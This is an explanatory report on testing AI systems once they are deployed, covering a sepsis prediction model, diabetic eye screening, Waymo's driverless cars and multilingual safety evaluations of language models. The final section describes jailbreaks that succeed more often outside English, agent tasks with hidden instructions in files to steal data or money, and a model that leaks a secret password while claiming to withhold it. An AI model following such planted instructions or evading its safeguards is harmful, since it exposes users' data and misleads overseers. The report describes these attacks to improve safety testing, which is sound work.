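| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
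| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even after local tuning, the same score could mean different things at different hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. An alarm set to 37 in Michigan would have missed many more patients.

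Oregon and MetroHealth show why the AUC is not enough. MetroHealth had the better AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis because sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon. With 60% of cases caught, 1,000 encounters produce about 38 correct alarms and 112 false ones in Oregon, where the specificity was 88%, and about 11 correct alarms and 39 false ones at MetroHealth, where it was 96%.

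The last row of the table describes patients for whom the model had no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total, compared with 54% at Emory. Part of that gap comes from how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which tuning the model cannot change.

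False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case that would begin within 12 hours. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours after the first substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local tuning. All four systems had tuned the model, and the new version also used a different type of model and a different definition of sepsis. Epic had trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, an international standard based on suspected infection and organ failure. The researchers scored it against the same definition, which removed one of the mismatches that had hurt the first version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the new version's results varied substantially with the definition.

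The alerts may also have affected the model's measured accuracy. A patient counts as having a suspected infection under Sepsis-3 only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, a false alarm can be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the change, which makes a large effect unlikely. The hospitals had also already been receiving alerts from the old version, so staff weren't reacting to them for the first time.

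The data cover between two and seventeen months after each launch, so they show how well a freshly tuned model works but give little evidence of how well it will work in its third year. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that, across Epic's products, AUCs in outside validations were highly variable and lower than the company's own, but nearly all the studies it covered tested first versions.

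### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in India, and treatment works best if doctors find it early. Google's system grades a photograph of the retina on a five-step scale from no disease to proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. It also checks for diabetic macular edema, swelling at the centre of the retina. Google developed it on more than 130,000 images from an American dataset and others from three Indian hospitals.

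*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme and compared it with the programme's human graders. For disease serious enough to refer, the system's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detected) was 97%, against 74% for the human graders. Its specificity was 96%, against their 98%. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade, and clinics also have to deal with unclear ones.

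For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The main difficulty the paper describes was meeting the system's requirements for image quality. The system checks that each photograph is good enough before grading it, and the clinics had limited resources and conditions that often fell short of what it required. A strict check protects the accuracy of the grades the system gives, but nurses may have to take another picture, and patients may have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes are healthy.

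Interviews at eleven clinics can reveal a problem that the archive test could not detect, because the researchers had removed every ungradable image before that test began. The interviews can't establish how often the system is right. Beede and colleagues therefore recommend doing such fieldwork alongside accuracy tests and before a system goes into wide use.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a prospective study, tested the system's accuracy in working clinics in the Thai screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The 7,651 patients received the system's result during their visit, and a retina specialist also read every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It led to referrals for 2,412 patients (31.5%), for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as the disease itself.

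That study showed more about the system's accuracy than about its benefits to the programme. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, listed open questions, including whether immediate results make patients more likely to follow up a referral and whether the system reduces human graders' work. Having specialists read every image made the trial safer, but a programme that continues to do so saves little of their time.

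### Checking 600,000 screenings with 4,537 photographs

The system has screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, through the Aravind eye hospitals. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the programme with random samples, because having specialists regrade every photograph would be too expensive for any hospital. About once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023, they drew roughly 400 images from across all the sites using the system. Three American ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each image and resolved their disagreements. The Aravind part of the sample contained 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites.

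Random selection lets a small sample represent the whole programme. Checking only the patients the system referred would be cheaper, because specialists examine them anyway, but it would miss any disease in patients the system had sent home. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the programme, so a random sample of 4,537 would be almost as informative about six million screenings as about 600,000.

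The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It underrated four patients with severe disease as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report that it referred every severe case. They estimate that it has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019, which is 3.7% of 600,000.

That 0% is uncertain because the sample contained only 146 severe cases. A system that failed to refer 2% of severe cases would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in a sample that size, and 2% of 22,200 is around 440 people. The scarcity of cases also makes the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) wider for sensitivity than for specificity. The sensitivity interval runs from 92.6% to 99.2%, while the specificity interval, which is based on thousands of healthy eyes, runs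 from 95.7% to 97.0%.

With macular edema included, the system did slightly worse, failing to refer 3.7% of patients with any sight-threatening disease. Such disease appeared in 10.1% of the gradable photographs in the sample. At the same rates, the system would have failed to refer about 2,200 patients across the whole programme. Some of them would still have seen an ophthalmologist, because the largest hospitals gave everyone a full examination. Some might not have had edema, because the graders had to judge it from deposits visible in a flat photograph, which is less reliable than a scan of the retina's layers.

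The results have two other limitations. The sample includes only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The main accuracy figures also cover only photographs that were good enough to grade. The system rejected 20.9% of photographs for retinopathy grading, whereas the human graders rejected 13.1%, so it must have rejected at least 351 that people could grade. Among patients over 60 the rejection rate was 32.5%, more than double the rate among younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully. Clinics tried up to three photographs per eye and then used drops to widen the pupils if none was usable. The rules required a referral for patients whose photographs were rejected, and many of them made a trip that would have been unnecessary with a clearer photograph.

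Brant and colleagues compared their results with earlier tests of the same system. The figures for the United States and France use the threshold that favoured sensitivity.

| Place and year | Test | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Stored images | Disease that needs referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Stored images | Disease that needs referral | 96.1% | 93.9% |
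| Thailand, 2019 | Stored images | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, 2019 | Live clinics, two groups of patients and two models | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
| Thailand, 2022 | Live clinics | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2025 | Random sample after launch | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity was a few points lower in the live clinics than on stored images, though some of the gap may come from the difference in targets. The table shows no drop comparable to the sepsis model's, which was from around 0.8 to 0.63.

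There is less evidence about change over time. In a Thai study that looked back at two yearly screenings of the same group, sensitivity was 95.0% in the first and 90.1% in the second, while specificity stayed at about 98%. Only 4,148 of the original 5,738 patients appear in the second screening, so the fall may reflect which patients returned. The Indian samples include 146 severe cases over eighteen quarters, or about eight per quarter, so a single miss would lower a quarter's sensitivity by more than 12 points. The published accuracy figures combine all four and a half years, so a poor final year could go unnoticed. To track sensitivity from quarter to quarter, the programme would have to regrade many more photographs.

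### Why the two records differ

Some of the contrast comes from the tasks. The eye system recognises a disease that is already visible in a photograph, and specialists can grade the same photograph again years later without knowing the system's result. The sepsis model predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, and the right answer depends on which definition researchers choose and on what doctors do in the meantime. Its poor results in Michigan are real, but a model with an easier task and a more stable standard for correct answers would have looked better in the same hospital.

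The two systems also differed in who tested them. Researchers at hospitals that used the sepsis model tested it, and they had no product to defend. Google employees took part in the Thai fieldwork and in the Indian study, along with employees of its sister company Verily. Random sampling and outside graders made it harder for them to produce a flattering result, but they still decided which images to exclude. An independent team could draw a new sample from Aravind's archive and keep the images on which graders disagree, which would show whether the exclusions had improved the result.

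The sepsis model's performance at each site depended on how ill the patients were, whether their infections began before or after admission, and how fast the laboratory worked, while the eye system's depended mainly on the conditions for taking photographs and the patients' ages. Staff could also notice the eye system's failures more easily. When a photograph was too poor, the system usually gave no grade, so the nurse knew at once that something was wrong. The first sepsis model still produced a score from 0 to 100 for the kinds of patients it handled badly, and staff could not tell from the score that they should trust it less.

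## Driverless cars: how many miles, and in which cities

The check on India's eye-screening programme found that the system had referred all 146 severe cases in the sample, but a sample of that size could not rule out a miss rate of 2%. Driverless cars present the same problem on a much larger scale, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the United States, about one person dies for every 92 million miles of driving. A million miles without a death is therefore almost no evidence of a driverless car's death rate.

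### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

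p ≈ 3/n.

For the 146 severe cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/146, or about 2%. This is not an estimate of the rate itself. A system with no failures in 100 trials may never fail, but that record is also consistent with any failure rate up to about 3%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars by treating each mile as a trial. Human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

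A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Testers could reduce it to about 64 million miles without a death by accepting 50% confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components. However, a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would then pass half the time.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A perfect record is the easiest case to analyse. Real fleets have crashes, so testers must compare two rates. If human drivers have a death rate λ₀ and the cars have a lower rate λ₁, the distance needed to show the difference with 95% confidence, and with an 80% chance of detecting it, is

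n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

Proving that driverless cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so a gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. Smaller improvements take far more miles to prove because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two death rates. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

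Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars never fail | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
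| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers also changes while the test is running. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

These calculations treat every mile as a test of the same car in the same conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driverless cars get new software several times a year. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, introduced one version across most of its fleet in mid-September 2025 and replaced it by mid-November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle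 safety regulator, so that version drove about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

Miles driven with earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one, since most of the software stays the same, but there is no formula for how much less weight to give them. A change that looks harmless can also have unexpected effects. The version from September 2025 caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

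### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Its cars were in about 183, which is 82% fewer. They were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

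The reductions in injury crashes and serious crashes are both far too large to be due to chance. The company gives 95% confidence intervals based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. For the 183 injury crashes, the interval is about 157 to 212, so the reduction is between 79% and 85% if the human benchmark is right. For the 3 serious crashes, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%.

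Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths, Waymo would only just reach the rule-of-three limit.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
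|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human benchmark crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does. San Francisco has the largest reduction mainly because its human drivers crash so often. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, even though the reduction in Phoenix looks smaller.

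A large percentage reduction can also occur by chance in a city where the cars have driven few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, because it had none in either. In Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/8.6, or 0.35 serious crashes per million miles. That is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the result could easily be luck. In Los Angeles the limit is 0.04 and the human rate is 0.15, so Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

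The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The advantage was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In some of them, a human driver probably hit a Waymo car from behind, which the Waymo car could do little to prevent unless its own needless braking caused the crash.

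### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo uses only data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, in the counties where it operates. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both cars' miles are in the total, so counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.

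Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, their rate should instead be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A taxi fleet with a rate of 1 would be 64% below the unadjusted human rate and 79% below the adjusted one. A system's overall accuracy is the same kind of weighted average, taken over kinds of paper form instead of parts of a city.

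Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary by city. The serious-injury and airbag figures, which do not use the correction, show reductions of 95% and 82%.

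The benchmark does not account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Driving late at night is riskier, so if taxis do more of it than other cars, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

### Objections and an outside check

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a 25-million-mile study it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The study therefore addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers.

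Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, has raised other objections, The Verge Today reported. One is that a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo answers that its data also include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

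The group also points out that Waymo's total is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The small fraction is not a statistical problem in itself, since a random sample of 4,537 photographs was enough to check 600,000 eye screenings. But Waymo's miles are not a random sample. They come from a few cities and, in these data, only from surface streets, so they do not show how the cars would do elsewhere.

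Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. This makes the comparison consistent, but a car that causes others to collide without being hit itself would not appear in the results.

Waymo carried out this analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and releases the underlying data, so others can repeat the work. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The study used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They were in 81% fewer injury crashes, which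 nearly matches Waymo's own figure.

The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but which figure to use for San Francisco depends on which crashes matter to the reader. IIHS also had to judge which crashes people would report. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

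### Where and when the cars may drive

A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate, which can include particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. A company uses the domain to control distribution shift by keeping its cars where conditions resemble those of its tests and expanding the area in steps.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the areas where driverless cars can operate. In Southern California, Waymo could operate mainly within the Los Angeles city limits until the DMV approved a larger territory in November 2025, CBS News reported. For San Diego, Waymo also needed permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

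Before each software release, Waymo tests the candidate against its own acceptance criteria and assembles a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Crash data from a new city come only after the cars start driving there. So far those data are encouraging. Austin and Atlanta have far fewer miles than the other cities, but their injury rates of 0.52 and 0.81 are similar to the 0.56 to 0.86 of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This is a form of external validation, though Waymo chose the cities and the streets. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the data provide no evidence about winter driving.

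Test mileage alone would not be enough to approve a new kind of vehicle. California's rules for heavy driverless trucks require up to 500,000 test miles and a safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Half a million miles without a crash would give an upper limit of 600 crashes per 100 million miles, about three times the reported rate for human drivers of all vehicles, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

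Restricting a driverless car to a mapped area does not protect it when conditions inside that area change. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road. Its system had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo recalled its software and removed flood-prone roads from its service areas. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.

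### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the problem to the September software version, which changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

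Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September. In October NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus and along its side while children were getting off. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

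According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November after the update, although Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. By late January the district had documented 23, Education Week (2026) reported, and it had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school.

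At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. Retesting only the driving software would not have caught this failure, because the car also relies on advice from remote assistants.

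In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is good evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer break, when the cars encounter fewer school buses. The rule of three should be applied here to encounters rather than miles, so showing that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a mistake.

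### A power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025 a fire cut power to parts of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's taxis stalled at the dark lights and blocked streets, delaying one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics. The cars also disrupted traffic during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

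During a power cut, a fleet's miles are no longer independent tests. On a normal day, a hundred cars driving a hundred miles each provide roughly 10,000 separate tests. When the lights fail across a city, every car runs the same software and meets the same problem at the same time, so 63 stranded cars amount to roughly one failed test. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and still have faced only a few such events. Crashes per mile also don't measure how the harm grows with the size of the fleet, from the nuisance of one stalled car to dozens that can block a fire engine's route.

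### A second repair that failed on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Seven cars did so on 18 May alone. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the company said in its recall filing that the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

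The cars started driving on freeways again on 29 July, after a software update. By November, three of them had driven into another closed construction zone, near Burlingame, and a fourth had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows it has fixed the problem, and the company then also halted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

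Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which the company had no remedy yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic at intersections and followed a collision, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

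Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling during the same period, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The crash rate can fall while the cars keep failing around closed lanes and stopped school buses, because those situations make up a tiny part of all driving and most mistakes there do not end in a crash.

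### Can simulation replace road miles?

If road testing would take 11 billion miles and each software version lasts a few months, nobody can prove a version safe by driving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded this and recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes as supplements to road testing. A simulator can present a rare danger thousands of times a day. It can also run the old and new software through the same situations, which removes much of the chance variation between their results. Nobody is hurt when the new version fails in simulation.

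Waymo has used this method to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. No practical amount of road testing could have produced that evidence before the cars went into service. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths than introducing cars slightly better than human drivers.

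The weakness of the Chandler study is that it included only crashes that people had caused, often in ways that software avoids by design, such as speeding or driving drunk. A sample of human crashes cannot contain mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as moving off in front of a school bus to get out of its way, and engineers would have to think of those mistakes before they could simulate them.

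Waymo's recent repairs are the best argument for testing on real roads. The company reports that its school-bus fix passed validation before release, but violations continued. It also returned its cars to freeways after an update meant to keep them out of construction zones, and they drove into one again. Some of the later failures may have had new causes, as when the remote assistant gave a wrong answer. That strengthens the case for real roads, because a simulation of the car alone leaves out the assistant.

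Much of the dispute is about how well simulations predict results on the road, which developers can check only for events that happen often enough. Waymo's 183 injury crashes provide enough data to compare a simulator's predicted injury rate with the real one. Waymo has too little data on deaths to do the same, so anyone who uses simulation to claim a low death rate has to assume that a simulator that is accurate about common crashes is also accurate about the rarest ones.

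## The same language model in different languages and software

A language model's safety record covers only the languages in which someone has tested it, much as Waymo's crash record covers only the cities where its cars have driven. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in Korean. Its test score can also change within one language if testers run it in a different harness, the software around the model.

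### Two models in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models, published two joint exercises in mid-2025 that compared languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that covered ordinary chat. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

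The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions and, for example, revealing a password. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked them. For some languages, they translated only part of the set. A third language model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not and noted whether it was a refusal. People then marked the same answers, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the judge.

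On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, but every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. On privacy, however, English was about 8% behind the best other language for one model and 14% behind for the other.

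Some of these differences don't show up in the averages. French and English scores were only about one point apart overall, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information. That set had 36 prompts, so the French advantage is two or three answers. On a set of 48 prompts, one model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer. The results come from a single run per language, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

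### When a model marks the answers

The judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures probably include disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, the judge and the markers agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time, but disagreed more often on whether it was a refusal.

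Japan's institute published enough detail to show how such errors affect a score. The table covers 400 answers from each model to questions about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to both people and the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge only | 0 | 0 |
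| Share acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Share acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors on acceptability raised the scores. They also shrank the gap between the models from about 13 points to 7.5.

Testers can't reliably correct for this by applying one model's detection rate to another. The judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers but only 37% of the second's. Doubling the number of flagged answers would be about right for the first model, but for the second it would give an estimate of 22 unacceptable answers, when people found 30. Testers therefore need to check a sample by hand for each model as well as each language.

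The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details anyway. It also missed some obvious failures. In one French test, it marked an attack as failed even though the model had disclosed the secret password, "Delta012". The model had replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012".

The human marks also have weaknesses. Markers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's. Some languages, including Farsi, had only one marker.

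### Agents in nine languages

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the other exercise, in which the institutes tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise used 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

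The larger of the two models passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. No language was consistently safer across the different kinds of task.

If a model's true pass rate were the same in all nine languages, chance would typically spread the measured rates over 10 to 12 points. The actual spreads were 24 and 21 points, so chance alone probably does not explain them. The cause may have been technical failures rather than differences in the models' safeguards. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that used it, which made the tool fail. An agent could fail the test because a technical problem kept it from completing a harmless task, even though it had done nothing dangerous. In English, about 30% of harmless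 tasks ended in such execution failures.

Automated scoring was also less reliable than in the chat exercise. One automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so comparing languages by their scores alone could make the model look less safe in Mandarin than it was.

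### Finding the cause of a lower score

Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 70% in another language. The 20-point gap may come from the scorer, the task, the translation or the model, and testers can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

Testers can first check the judge's scoring by asking bilingual people to mark both sets of answers without seeing its verdicts. They can also test the judge directly by having it mark an answer and its translation. In the chat exercise, the judge flagged a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons, but did not flag an English version whose hero was called Caleb. Canada's institute reported this as a sign of possible bias, but the name, the language and the ballad itself had all changed. Having the judge mark the same ballad in both languages, with each name, would show whether the name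 or the language affected its verdict.

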